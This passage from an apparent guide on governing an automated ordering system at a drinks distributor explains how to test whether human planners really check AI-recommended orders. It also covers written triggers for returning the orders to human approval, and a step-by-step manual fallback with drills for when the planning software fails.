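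Planted errors need to resemble real ones, since anybody can spot an order for 10,000 cases of juice. Even realistic ones may lead to an overestimate of how many errors planners normally catch, because planting makes errors less rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. The higher frequency is also a reason to keep planting errors, because planners who find something every week have more reason to keep looking.

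A high approval rate can mean that the orders are good or that planners aren't reading them, so the test should include some orders with deliberate errors. If planners approve 98% of ordinary orders and 95% of those with planted errors, they aren't checking properly. Time per case is another clue, because a planner who approves a doubtful stock count in 15 seconds hasn't called the warehouse. But review time is a poor target, since anyone can leave a screen open for ten minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding recommendations doesn't hurt their careers when their employer measures throughput.

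Planners who only approve orders may forget how to work out the quantities themselves, and new planners may never learn. Once a month, each planner could spend an hour using the records to choose quantities for ten past orders, with the recommendations hidden, and then compare those quantities with what sold.

### Returning a class to approval

The distributor should write down the triggers for withdrawal before the class starts to run automatically, when nobody yet has a success to defend.

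| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious error in an order that has gone out | Stop all orders that share its supplier or setting the same day |
| Six errors in the last 180 random checks | Return the class to the previous program |
| Costs clearly above those of the comparison group for two months | Return the class to the previous program |
| A retrained model or a new data source | Record the new version's orders for two weeks before using them |
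| Planners catch fewer than 40% of planted errors | Move no class to a later stage |

Suppose planners catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they check. In 180 checks, they will find six or more errors about 2% of the time if the error rate is still 2%, and about 63% of the time if it has risen to 6%. An alarm from an error monitor should prompt a check but not a withdrawal, because false alarms are common.

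The distributor can't return the whole drinks class to planner approval, because 900 orders would take 150 hours and planners have only 30 to spare. It therefore has to keep the previous program in working order, use that program to place most of the orders, and have planners approve only the riskiest.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents with AI agents and found failures that an approval step would have missed. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how the company had set up the system as well as on the model. The distributor should therefore test its stop procedure on a normal Monday and confirm that no orders go out.

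If all the planning software fails, planners will have to run the orders by hand:

1. Stop every automatic release, including scheduled jobs, and list the orders that have already gone out.
2. Get stock, open orders and last week's sales from a copy saved the night before.
3. For stable products, order what customers bought last week.
4. Spend the available hours on items without substitutes, confirmed promotions and final purchases.
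5. Enter every order in the system before restarting it, or it will order the same goods again.
6. Restart with one supplier, compare its orders with the manual ones, and then release the rest.

The third step works because the formula gives much the same order when its target is steady. If shops bought 58 cases of juice last week, stock fell 58 cases further below the target, and an order for 58 replaces them. A spreadsheet can calculate the orders for all stable products at once, though someone has to correct the figure for any product that ran out.

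Planners should practise the procedure twice a year with one supplier and time it. The juice supplier loads its truck at noon on Wednesday, so if the drill takes until Thursday, the distributor needs a faster procedure.
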